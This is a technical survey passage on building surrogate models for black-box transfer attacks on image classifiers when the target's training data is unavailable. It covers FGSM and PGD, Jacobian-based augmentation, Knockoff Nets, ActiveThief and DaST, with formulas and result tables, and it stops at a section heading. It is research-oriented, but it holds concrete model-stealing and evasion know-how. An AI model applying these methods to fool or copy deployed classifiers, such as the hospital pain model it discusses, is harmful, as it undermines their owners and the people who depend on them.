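# Surrogate models for black-box transfer attacks when the target's training data is unavailable

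## Transfer attacks and the missing training data

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list; the class with the highest score is its answer. An adversarial image is an ordinary image with a small change to its pixels, chosen so that the classifier gets it wrong but a person sees the same picture. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that classifiers fail far more often on adversarial images than on images with random noise, even when the noise is a much larger change.

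An attacker who has a classifier's weights can easily find a change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. Without the weights, they can train their own model, find a change that fools it, and submit the altered image to the original classifier. This is called a transfer attack. The original classifier is the target model, and the attacker's model is the surrogate (also called a substitute, clone or student). Much of the research on transfer attacks let the attacker train the surrogate on the same images as the target. Real attackers often don't have those images, and researchers know much less about what the attack can do without them.

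### Making an adversarial image

To train a classifier, its developer adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss J, a number that is large when the model gives the true class y a low probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels: how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

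x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the gradient of the loss is +0.80, −0.10, +0.02 and −1.50. Moving each pixel by ε = 0.03 in the direction of its gradient's sign gives 0.23, 0.47, 0.73 and 0.37. The third pixel hardly affects the loss, but it moves as far as the fourth because the step uses only the gradient's sign. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, here 0.03 × 2.42, or about 0.07. For a fixed ε, this increase tends to grow with the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with the same ε, even an average absolute gradient of 0.001 would add about 4.5 to the loss, enough to reduce the probability of the true class from 90% to about 1%.

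Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. They attributed these errors to the near-linear behaviour of neural networks, which the arithmetic above assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) weakened that explanation. It found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The arithmetic therefore reasonably explains why many tiny changes add up, but it does not predict how much the loss will change.

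Because the network bends, the gradient at the starting image soon goes out of date. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes a small step of size α, computes the gradient again, and repeats:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) }

The Clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 and used min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 20 steps for ε = 16. They compared the methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. A single FGSM step halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest ε, but larger values lowered it little further until ε passed 32. BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM for every ε below 48.

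*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that uses the same update. Its projection is the clipping step under a more general name. It adds a random starting point inside the permitted region and restarts from other points. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times for each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that an attack that uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better.

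That conclusion concerns the surrogate, the model whose gradients the attacker holds. A perturbation can also overfit the surrogate and fail on other models. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, describes families of techniques meant to prevent this, such as smoothing the gradient over several steps or randomly transforming the image before each step.

### Why the attacker trains a surrogate

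All of these methods need a gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights, but a classifier behind an online service returns only answers. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) groups the ways around this by how the attacker uses those answers. A score-based attack sends many variants of one image to the target and tracks how the scores change. A decision-based attack does the same using only the winning class. Both need new queries for every image they attack, where a query is one image sent and one answer received. A transfer attack makes its queries, if any, while training the surrogate. It can then produce any number of adversarial images without querying the target again. It is also the natural choice when the target accepts no queries at all.

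Transfer attacks work because models that learn the same task tend to make related mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues crafted adversarial images on a deep network and tested them on a much simpler linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when they replaced the linear classifier with a radial basis function network, which responds to images in a very different way.

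*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) turned this into a procedure. The attacker generates synthetic images, sends them to the target, trains a surrogate on the target's outputs and uses the surrogate to craft adversarial images. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the approach to targets that are not neural networks, such as support vector machines and decision trees, and tested it on commercial platforms. According to Mahmood and Rathbun, though, the attacker in the original attack started with part of the target's training data.

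### What the numbers measure

The perturbation budget is the largest change the attack allows. Most papers state it in the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which limits the change to any single pixel value. The ℓ₂ norm limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels can change a lot. A budget of 8 on the scale of 0 to 255 is the same as 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale of 0 to 1. Kurakin and colleagues went no higher than 16 out of 255 in their later experiments, because up to that size people see slight noise or nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST, which is about 64 on the scale of 0 to 255. They justified it by the fact that the digits are almost pure black and white, which is not true of photographs.

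An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular class. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that produce the result the attacker wanted, but papers compute it differently. Suppose a target classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The attacker alters all 1,000 and turns 600 of the 900 correct answers into wrong ones, while the 100 that were already wrong stay wrong. *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) counts only images the target originally classified correctly, and would report 67%. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) subtracts the accuracy after the attack from the accuracy before it, and would report 60 points. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports the accuracy that remains,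 which would be 30% here, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

For the surrogate itself there are two yardsticks, which Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define as probabilities over images x from some chosen distribution. With S for the surrogate, T for the target and y for the true class:

accuracy = Pr[ S(x) = y ], fidelity = Pr[ S(x) = T(x) ]

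Here S(x) and T(x) are the classes that the surrogate and the target score highest. Accuracy is how often the surrogate predicts the correct class, and fidelity is how often it predicts the same class as the target, even when the target is wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate may agree on every image, or on as few as 80% if they never misclassify the same image. Jagielski and colleagues argue that fidelity matters more for a transfer attack, because more adversarial images transfer from a high-fidelity surrogate. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) makes the same distinction.

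The limit on a surrogate's fidelity depends heavily on which images are tested. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained surrogates for a classifier of clothing images, using the same images and the target's labels. Randomness in training alone limited agreement with the target to about 93.4% on ordinary test images and to 67.1% on FGSM images with a budget of 25/255. A surrogate can therefore closely match the target on a test set and still disagree with it on a third of the inputs the attacker cares about.

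Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. If the target returns probabilities, the surrogate can learn from all of them, often after they are softened by raising each probability p to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. With a temperature τ of 2, the scores 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The smaller scores show which wrong classes came close, which a label alone does not show.

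Distillation needs images to send to the target. If the attacker has no real ones, a generator can supply them by turning vectors of random numbers into images. This neural network normally learns from real photographs, so without them the attacker must train it on another signal, such as the disagreement between surrogate and target, as DaST does. Combining distillation with such a generator is called adversarial distillation.

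### The shared training set

Richards and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that transfer studies had assumed an attacker who knew nothing of the target's weights but had its exact training set and list of classes. Mądry and colleagues, for example, describe a transfer attacker as someone who may know the rough architecture and the training data. The practice continued in December 2025, when Awad and colleagues compared 36 architectures using only ImageNet classifiers as surrogates and targets. Holding the data fixed was sensible for their purpose, which was to find out whether training a model to resist attacks also makes it a better surrogate. But the owner of a privately trained classifier can learn little from their success figures about an attacker who lacks the data.

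The survey by Suya and colleagues found that by 2023, the largest category of attacks that make no queries, by far, was the one where the attacker's data, or the data used to train a downloaded surrogate, matched the target's. They found no attack designed for someone who has plenty of images from a source that overlaps only partly with the target's, or not at all. They considered this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, since anyone can collect roughly similar images from the internet.

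Richards and colleagues give several examples of targets for which a shared training set is implausible:

- A hospital might use a model that reads pain from patients' faces. Someone seeking drugs has a motive to fool it and no means of querying it. They could photograph faces themselves, but medicine has many competing classifications of pain, so they would not know which labels the model uses.
- Anti-virus products sort malicious programs into families, and each product has its own list, which keeps changing. Here the adversary is no thought experiment: malware authors work at evading detection.
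- Companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely their labelled data. Some models serve only internal purposes, and some include classes that the company has not disclosed. Production systems may have millions of classes.

The assumption is sometimes plausible. Jagielski and colleagues note that many image classifiers start from a public pre-trained model, which the owner then adapts to a new task. The attacker can download the same model, including whatever it learned from its original training data. Even if the owner keeps the fine-tuning data private, the attacker may therefore still have something in common with the target.

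### Four kinds of access

Without the training set, the attacker's options depend on how many queries they can make, what a query returns, which real images they have and whether they know the classes.

Some attackers make no queries. In the setting Richards and colleagues study, the attacker submits altered images once, sees no response, and loses their chance if the attempt alerts the defender. Others can query, but rate caps, fees or the fear of being noticed limit how often. Suya and colleagues mention one case with practically no limit, in which the attacker owns the device the model runs on but its weights are locked in encrypted hardware. The number of queries used varies enormously, and good images can replace many of them. Zhou and colleagues used 20 million queries to train surrogates without real images. Jagielski and colleagues needed 250 to reach 87.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10,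 but their attacker had the target's own training images, without the labels.

For each query, the target model may return only the top class, the top class with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the probabilities of all classes, or the raw values from which it computes those probabilities. Most work studies either label-only access or access to all the probabilities. Gradients are much easier to estimate from probabilities than from labels, because a slight change to an image shifts the probabilities a little but usually leaves the top class unchanged. Services that return the top few scores are common, but Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for them.

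Proxy data are real images from a source other than the target's training set. Suya and colleagues grade them by how much they overlap with the target's data and whether there are enough to train a decent model. They also count a pre-trained model as indirect access to the images it was trained on. For example, an attacker who downloads an ImageNet classifier has indirect access to more than a million images, even if they have no images of their own.

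An attacker who can query the target will usually learn its classes from the answers, as Jagielski and colleagues observe. Without queries, the attacker has to guess. An untargeted attack can tolerate a wrong guess, since any error counts as success. Knowing the class names becomes useful when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, or wants to describe the images they need to a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, often guided by a text prompt.

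The table matches the main combinations to the procedures they permit. The query counts are orders of magnitude.

| Queries | What a query returns | Real images or ready-made models | Class names | Procedure open to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | A few images from the task, proxy data, or a pre-trained model | Known or guessed | No-query surrogate |
| Hundreds | Label or probabilities | Proxy data or a pre-trained model | Learnt from the answers | No-query surrogate, then refined on the target's answers |
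| Thousands or more | Label or probabilities | Plenty of proxy data | Not needed | Training on real images that the target labels |
| Thousands or more | Label or probabilities | No images, but a ready-made diffusion model | Needed for text prompts | Training on diffusion images that the target labels |
| Millions | Probabilities | None | Not needed | Adversarial distillation, using the surrogate's gradients or estimates of the target's |
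| Millions | Label only | None | Not needed | Adversarial distillation, mostly using the surrogate's gradients |

An attacker with more access can always use a method that requires less. Without queries, images or a pre-trained model, an attacker has almost nothing to build a surrogate from. Suya and colleagues found only one attack for this situation, which directly manipulates the image's frequency content.

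### What "data-free" can mean

In its strictest common use, "data-free" means that no real image is used to train the surrogate, either directly or through another model. DaST meets this standard because its generator and surrogate both start from random weights. Other papers use the word when the attacker collects no images but uses a generator that somebody else trained on real photographs. By the reasoning that Suya and colleagues apply to pre-trained classifiers, this attacker does have data, and how much it helps depends on how closely those photographs resemble the target's training images. A third usage also lets the attacker know the class names. This reveals very little if the target classifies dogs and aeroplanes, but for the hospital's pain model it would reveal what Richards and colleagues expect the attacker not to know.

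Researchers can also use real images to decide when to stop training the surrogate. The stopping rule in DaST's published algorithm refers to the surrogate's accuracy and success rate, and measuring accuracy on the task requires labelled images from it. The assumptions behind a "data-free" result therefore depend on how the researchers chose the final surrogate, as well as on what they trained it on.

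Under each of these senses, the attacker still needs images to attack. FGSM, BIM and PGD all start from an existing image x, and Zhou and colleagues perturbed real test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the target had classified correctly. In practice, this requirement is easy to meet. The patient who wants to mislead the pain model needs only a picture of their own face, whereas training a surrogate in the ordinary way would take thousands of labelled faces.

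## Training on real images labelled by the target

An attacker without the target's training data can still get labels by querying the target, but needs images to send. If they have only a hundred or so, they can make more by altering those. An attacker with a large public collection must choose which images to send and hope that some resemble the target's training data.

### Growing a training set from a few images

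The method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, known as Jacobian-based augmentation, works in rounds:

1. The attacker collects a few seed images that represent the task, such as ten drawings of each digit.
2. They send the images to the target and record the winning class for each.
3. They train a surrogate from scratch on all the images labelled so far.
4. From each image they make a new one, moving every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the surrogate's score for the class the target named.
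5. They add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

Write Dₖ for the set of images after k rounds, T(x) for the target's answer and p(c|x) for the surrogate's probability of class c. The update is:

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ { x + λ · sign(∇ₓ p(c|x)) : x ∈ Dₖ, c = T(x) }

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel, and the formula uses its row for class c. The cross-entropy loss is −log p(c|x), so its gradient has the opposite sign. The step therefore reverses FGSM and raises the surrogate's probability for the target's label. If the target correctly classifies the four-pixel image from the FGSM example, λ = 0.1 gives a new image with the values 0.10, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50. The method aims to collect labels where the surrogate's output changes fastest. The researchers also tried querying with random noise, but those surrogates failed to learn.

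The set doubles each round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. Each image requires one query. To slow this growth, the attacker can augment only a random sample of fixed size after the first few rounds, which cuts the ten-round total to 3,600. The attacker can also flip the sign of λ every few rounds. Otherwise, repeated steps push pixels past the valid range, where clipping undoes the change. Flipping the sign raised the surrogate's fidelity to a digit classifier from 78.01% to 89.28% after nine rounds, or to 82.90% when combined with random sampling.

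The researchers tested the attack on three commercial services. They uploaded MNIST training images, let each service train a classifier by an undisclosed procedure, and then attacked the classifier using only the labels it returned. The table shows how often each hosted model misclassified adversarial images made with FGSM at ε = 0.3.

| Hosted model | Clean accuracy | Seeds | Queries | Surrogate | Misclassified |
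|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 94.97% | 150 test images | 9,600 | Neural network | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 94.97% | 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | Neural network | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | 100 test images | 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | 100 test images | 2,000, with both refinements | Logistic regression | 95.83% |
| Google | 92% | 100 test images | 800 | Logistic regression | 88.94% |
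| Google | 92% | 100 test images | 2,000, with both refinements | Logistic regression | 97.72% |

The researchers took these seeds from MNIST's separate test set or drew them on a laptop trackpad. The seeds were not the target's training data, although Mahmood and Rathbun describe them that way. The drawn digits produced a much less accurate surrogate (67.00% instead of 81.20%), but the attack's success rate fell by less than six points, so a few handwritten digits were enough even when none came from MNIST.

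The rates look less alarming given how large the perturbation budget was. An ε of 0.3 is about 77 on the scale of 0 to 255, nearly five times the largest budget in Kurakin and colleagues' later experiments. On colour photographs of traffic signs, the same budget fooled a locally trained target 64.24% to 69.03% of the time, from 500 or 1,000 seeds. The paper describes this change as hard for people to notice, which seems to understate how visible it is. Amazon's model was also easy to attack because, according to the service's documentation, it was a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and little capacity to resist such attacks. The rates for the hosted models also include the 5% to 8% of digits that those models already got wrong.

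On the traffic signs, adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from two surrogates with 71.42%, so a surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to the attack's success. Against a local digit classifier with ε = 0.4, surrogates with nine different architectures had success rates between 43.48% and 75.74%, and the best one copied the target's architecture, although the paper concludes that the choice of architecture matters little.

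*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the method's success is limited to small datasets. *D-ADD* (2025) adds that surrogates built this way classify much less accurately than those from other attacks, because the method aims only to approximate the target's decision boundaries.

### Choosing from a large public collection

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, used no seed images. Their attacker knows nothing about the target's training images or even what its classes mean, but has many unrelated photographs, such as the 1.2 million in ImageNet. The attacker sends some of these to the target, collects the probabilities it returns, and trains a network pre-trained on ImageNet to reproduce them, using cross-entropy with the target's probabilities in place of true labels. A bird classifier has no correct label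 for a photograph of a dog, but it still returns a probability for each of its 200 classes, and these probabilities contain some information about how it separates birds.

The simplest way to choose images is at random. The risk is that many queries go to images that teach the surrogate little. Orekondy and colleagues therefore also tried an adaptive strategy. It arranges the attacker's own image labels in a tree, for example from animal to bird to sparrow. At each fork it picks a branch z with probability π(z), which is proportional to exp H(z), where H(z) is a preference that starts out favouring no leaf over any other. At the bottom it draws an image with that label, queries the target and computes a reward r. It then updates the preference for each branch it took:

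H(z) ← H(z) + α · (r − r̄) · (1 − π(z))

Here r̄ is the average recent reward and α is a step size that shrinks as the strategy revisits z. Labels that bring above-average rewards come up more often. The reward can combine three quantities:

- *Certainty* is the gap between the target's two highest probabilities. A large gap suggests that the image resembles something the target was trained on.
- *Diversity* adds up, over all classes, how far the target's probability exceeds its recent average. It stops the strategy from sending endless images of a single class.
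- *Loss* is the cross-entropy between the target's answer and the surrogate's. It favours images on which the two still disagree.

The authors found that the adaptive strategy saves queries in some settings, and that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as $30. But later researchers often used the random strategy. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) avoids the adaptive one because unusual query patterns could expose the attacker, and still describes the attack's performance as state of the art.

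### Letting the surrogate pick the next queries

Active learning methods choose which examples to label when labelling them all would take too much time or money. In *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) applied these methods to the case of an attacker who has 100,000 ImageNet images, sees only the target's labels and can query only a fraction of the images. Their method is now better known as ActiveThief.

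The attacker sets aside 20% of the query budget for validation images and spends another 10% on a random first batch. After training a surrogate on that batch, they run it on all the remaining images, which costs no queries. Its outputs determine which images to send next, and the cycle repeats, usually ten times. Pal and colleagues compared several ways of choosing:

- *Uncertainty* takes the images for which the surrogate's probabilities have the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, meaning that it is least sure of the class.
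- *K-center* repeatedly takes the image whose probabilities lie farthest from those of every image already chosen, so that the batch covers many kinds of answer.
- *Adversarial* finds the smallest change that makes the surrogate switch class, and takes the images that need the least change. These lie closest to its decision boundaries.
- *Adversarial + K-center* shortlists images near the boundaries and then picks a varied subset of them.

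The combined strategy, listed as "Chosen" in the table, won 13 of 20 comparisons. The table shows the surrogate's fidelity on the target's own test set. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Target | 100,000 noise images | 10,000 random | 10,000 chosen | 30,000 random | 30,000 chosen | All 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 17.6% | 62.4% | 73.5% | 71.6% | 83.4% | 84.2% |
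| CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 63.8% | 61.5% | 76.8% | 78.4% | 81.6% |
| Traffic signs | 45.5% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 91.4% |

Real photographs work much better than noise, even when they are unrelated to clothes or road signs. The benefit of choosing them carefully varies. On Fashion-MNIST, 30,000 chosen images did almost as well as the whole collection. On CIFAR-10, the gain was under two points, and with 10,000 queries the combined strategy did worse than random selection. One plausible reason for the difference is that ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so a random sample already covers its classes, whereas few photographs resemble a particular garment to a clothing classifier.

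The type of answer the target returned mattered more than the choice of images. When it returned probabilities, 10,000 queries gave a fidelity of 82.1% on Fashion-MNIST, 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and 86.9% on the traffic signs. When it returned only labels, 30,000 well-chosen queries gave similar fidelity, so hiding the probabilities roughly tripled the number of queries needed in these tests.

### When the public images do not fit

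Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) asked whether Knockoff Nets is a realistic threat in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. They first reproduced the attack by querying the target with 100,000 random ImageNet images and receiving full probabilities in return. The target and the surrogate started from the same pre-trained network. The table lists their targets by how many classes they share with ImageNet.

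| Target | Classes | Classes also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (Caltech) | 256 | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 2.4 |
| Bird species | 200 | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | None, but related animals and vehicles | 94.6% | 88.2% | 6.4 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | None | 98.1% | 94.8% | 3.3 |
| Retina scans | 5 | None | 71.1% | 53.5% | 17.6 |

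The results broadly agree where the two papers share a target. Orekondy and colleagues had reported accuracies of 75.4% for the Caltech surrogate (target 78.8%), 68.0% for birds (target 76.5%) and 47.7% for retinas (target 58.1%).

As expected, the loss was smallest for ordinary objects and largest for medical scans. Between these extremes, class overlap with ImageNet was a poor predictor of the loss. The traffic-sign surrogate lost only 3.3 points, even though traffic signs share no class with ImageNet.

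Atli and colleagues then attacked the other four targets with retina scans instead of ImageNet photographs, and the surrogates' accuracy fell to between 3.9% and 41.9%. This is their strongest evidence that the attack depends on the attacker's images, but it tests an extreme case because retina scans differ from birds and road signs and also look much like one another. A varied collection of irrelevant images may do far better than a uniform one, as the ImageNet results for traffic signs suggest.

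Atli and colleagues also found that the attack works less well when the target did not start from a pre-trained network. Against a small traffic-sign classifier trained from scratch, with an accuracy of 91.5%, the surrogate reached only 54.5%. Against a similar CIFAR-10 model with 84.5%, it reached 61.4%. They attribute this to architecture, but their figures point at least as much to pre-training. When the surrogate had a different architecture but both models were pre-trained, its accuracy on the traffic signs fell only from 94.8% to 90.1%. Part of the apparent success of Knockoff Nets may therefore come from what the two models had in common before the first query. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, identifies pre-trained models as a part of the attacker's knowledge that earlier work overlooked.

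The other condition is a target that returns only the winning class. In that experiment, switching from probabilities to labels cut the surrogate's accuracy from 54.8% to 18.0% on birds and from 68.5% to 41.9% on Caltech. Atli and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of classes, because a single label conveys relatively less when there are hundreds. This does not fit all of their results, since the 43-class traffic-sign surrogate lost 0.8 points while the 10-class CIFAR-10 surrogate lost 17.5. By contrast, Pal and colleagues' label-only surrogates agreed with a CIFAR-10 target on 81.6% of test images after 100,000 queries, though that target was a smaller network and the surrogate shared its architecture.

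Atli and colleagues also answer their own objection by pointing out that an attacker who knows what the target does can look for suitable images in public datasets, search engines or data vendors' catalogues. Such images would make a better surrogate, and the queries would look like those of an ordinary customer. They conclude that a strong but realistic attacker can copy complex classifiers without being noticed. They did not measure a surrogate trained this way, but the expected improvement follows from their other results if unsuitable images caused the losses there.

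*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that reported successes mostly reflect the data the attacker already had, and so greatly overstate what the queries contribute. This criticism matters most when the harm is the theft of the model's value. It matters less to someone planning a transfer attack, who does not care whether the surrogate learned from the target or from good proxy data. It does matter to an owner who hopes to stop the attack by capping queries, since an attacker with excellent images may need few of them.

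All these figures measure how well the surrogate classifies unaltered images, not how often attacks succeed, because this research aimed to copy the model. Oliynyk and colleagues note that many papers on black-box adversarial images measure only transfer and leave out the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity. A copy with 90% fidelity deserves more concern than one with 20%, but only running the attack can show what share of adversarial images fool the target.

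### Where the method stands in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train surrogates on public images, mostly with methods from 2019. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) attacks medical classifiers, one of which detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. The attacker's proxy data include 13,032 public ultrasound images, which show lungs rather than gallbladders. The attack is limited to 5,000 queries and uses K-center to select the images to query in five rounds. Its main addition is to also train the surrogate on the unqueried proxy images, which improves the surrogate's accuracy. An attacker can also use proxy images to train a generator that produces further queries.

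*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets with adaptive choice and the loss reward. It splits each dataset into 60% for the target, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing, so the attacker's data comes from the same source as the target's. The results therefore don't measure how much performance drops with mismatched images, and readers can tell little about an attacker's data from the method's name alone. Active learning is also used beyond classifiers. *ALDEN* (2026), which cites ActiveThief as a forerunner, uses it to extract private data from systems that look up documents before answering.

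*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that Knockoff Nets needs thousands of queries, while attacks that generate their own images need millions. An attacker with passable public images therefore has good reason to try using them first.

### Signs that the images are wrong

An attacker can often tell from the target's answers, before training anything, that the images were a poor choice. When Pal and colleagues sent uniform noise to their targets, the digit classifier mostly answered "6" and the CIFAR-10 classifier mostly answered "frog". Some classes almost never appeared in the answers, so the surrogate had almost no examples of them to learn from. Its fidelity on CIFAR-10 was 10.6%, about what a model would get by always answering "frog".

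A surrogate can agree with the target on most held-out queries and still be useless on real test images. For example, if the target labels 90% of the queries "frog", a surrogate that always predicts "frog" will agree with it on 90% of the held-out queries. An attacker can detect this problem without any extra queries by counting the labels in each class.

Real photographs can also produce a class imbalance, though a milder one. When Atli and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model using ImageNet images, the target labelled few of them as deer or horses. The surrogate's accuracy was 84% on deer and 79% on horses, compared with the target's 95% and 96%. On cats the gap was only three points. They suggest adding images for the scarce classes or discarding some that the target labelled with low confidence. The diversity reward in Knockoff Nets and the K-center rule in ActiveThief automatically favour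 a more even spread of labels.

Even if the target's labels are spread evenly across the classes, the images may still be unsuitable, because a classifier assigns a class to every image, even one unlike its training data. Unlike an outside attacker, an owner testing their own model can compare the surrogate with the target class by class on real test images.

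## Training an image generator against the surrogate

An attacker with no real images can still query the target with random noise, but a surrogate trained on the responses usually learns little. Adversarial distillation replaces the noise with images from a generator trained to produce inputs on which the surrogate and the target disagree. Zhou and colleagues believed that their 2020 method, DaST, was the first to train a surrogate for transfer attacks without any real data.

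DaST adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN). In an ordinary GAN, a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. DaST works without real photographs, so it replaces the discriminator with the surrogate and compares the surrogate's answers with the target's. The generator is trained only to make images for which the surrogate does not yet predict the target's answer, so the images need not look like digits or animals.

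### One round of training

Each round has four steps:

1. The generator turns a batch of random vectors into images.
2. The attacker sends the images to the target and records its answers.
3. The attacker adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce its disagreement with those answers.
4. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights to increase the disagreement.

The measure of disagreement, d, depends on what the target returns. Write t_c and s_c for the probabilities that the target and the surrogate give to class c, and y for the target's top class. For a single image:

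with probabilities: d = √( Σ_c (t_c − s_c)² )

with labels only: d = −log s_y

The disagreement d between the surrogate and the target is either the Euclidean distance between their lists of probabilities or the surrogate's cross-entropy loss with the target's label in place of the true one. The surrogate's loss is d. The main part of the generator's loss is exp(−d), which falls as the disagreement grows.

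Suppose there are two classes, and for some image the target returns (0.9, 0.1) and the surrogate returns (0.6, 0.4). The probabilities differ by 0.3 and −0.3, so d = √0.18, or about 0.42, and exp(−d) is about 0.65. If the surrogate's next update changes its output to (0.8, 0.2), d drops to 0.14 and exp(−d) rises to 0.87, so the image is less useful to the generator. If the surrogate returned (0.2, 0.8) for another image and the target returned (0.9, 0.1), d would be 0.99 and exp(−d) would be only 0.37.

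Zhou and colleagues use the exponential to keep training stable. A plain −d would also reward disagreement, but when the target returns only labels, it could fall without limit as s_y, the surrogate's probability for the target's label, approached zero. The exponential stays between 0 and 1. With labels only, it equals exp(log s_y) = s_y, so the generator is trained to lower this probability for each image.

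To adjust the generator, the attacker needs the gradient of d with respect to the pixels. They can compute the part that passes through the surrogate but not the part that passes through the target, because they don't have the target's weights. The simplest solution is to treat the target's output as fixed and use only the surrogate's part. Training then pushes the generator toward images that change the surrogate's output, whether or not the target's output would change too. Later methods use extra queries to estimate the target's part.

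If the surrogate matched the target on every generated image, d would be zero and the generator would have no disagreement left to find. Zhou and colleagues argue that adversarial images made on such a surrogate would succeed as often as those made with the target's own gradients. This holds only if the generated images cover the kinds of input the attacker wants to alter. If the generator makes only a narrow range of images, d can reach zero even when the surrogate has learned very little. Zhou and colleagues recognised this danger, and much of DaST's design is an attempt to avoid it.

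### A branch for every class

The generator has one branch for each class. To make an image, the attacker draws a random vector z and a random class number n, and passes z through branch n, which enlarges it into a rough image. All the branches share a final set of layers, which turns the rough image into the final image G(z, n). Drawing n at random should produce similar numbers of images from every class.

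The branches need a reason to differ from one another, which a second term in the generator's loss provides. Ideally, this label-control loss would be the cross-entropy between the target's answer and the requested class n. Minimising it, however, would require the target's gradients. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the target with the surrogate, on the grounds that the surrogate's answers approach the target's as training goes on:

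L_C = −log s_n( G(z, n) )

L_G = exp(−d) + 0.2 · L_C

All their experiments use a weight of 0.2. The table shows the generator's total loss in the two-class example when the target returns (0.9, 0.1).

| Surrogate's answer | d | exp(−d) | Total loss if n is the first class | Total loss if n is the second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.19 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
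| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The two terms reinforce each other when the requested class is the second one, but they conflict when it is the first, and a large disagreement then lowers the total loss only slightly. The image with the lowest loss in the table is one that the surrogate confidently assigns to the requested class while the target assigns it to the other. The label-control term therefore spreads the surrogate's predictions across the classes, but it spreads the target's predictions only to the extent that the two models already agree. Its effect on the target's predictions is weakest at the start, when the surrogate has random weights and which images it classifies as a "3" has nothing to do with how the target classifies them.

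The attacker also has to know how many classes the target has in order to set up the branches. They can count the classes if the target returns all its probabilities, but if it returns only labels, they must guess or collect answers until new classes stop appearing. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* that the generator becomes extremely large as the number of classes grows. Ten branches are manageable, but the generator would need a thousand to attack a classifier for all of ImageNet.

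### How often the attacks succeeded

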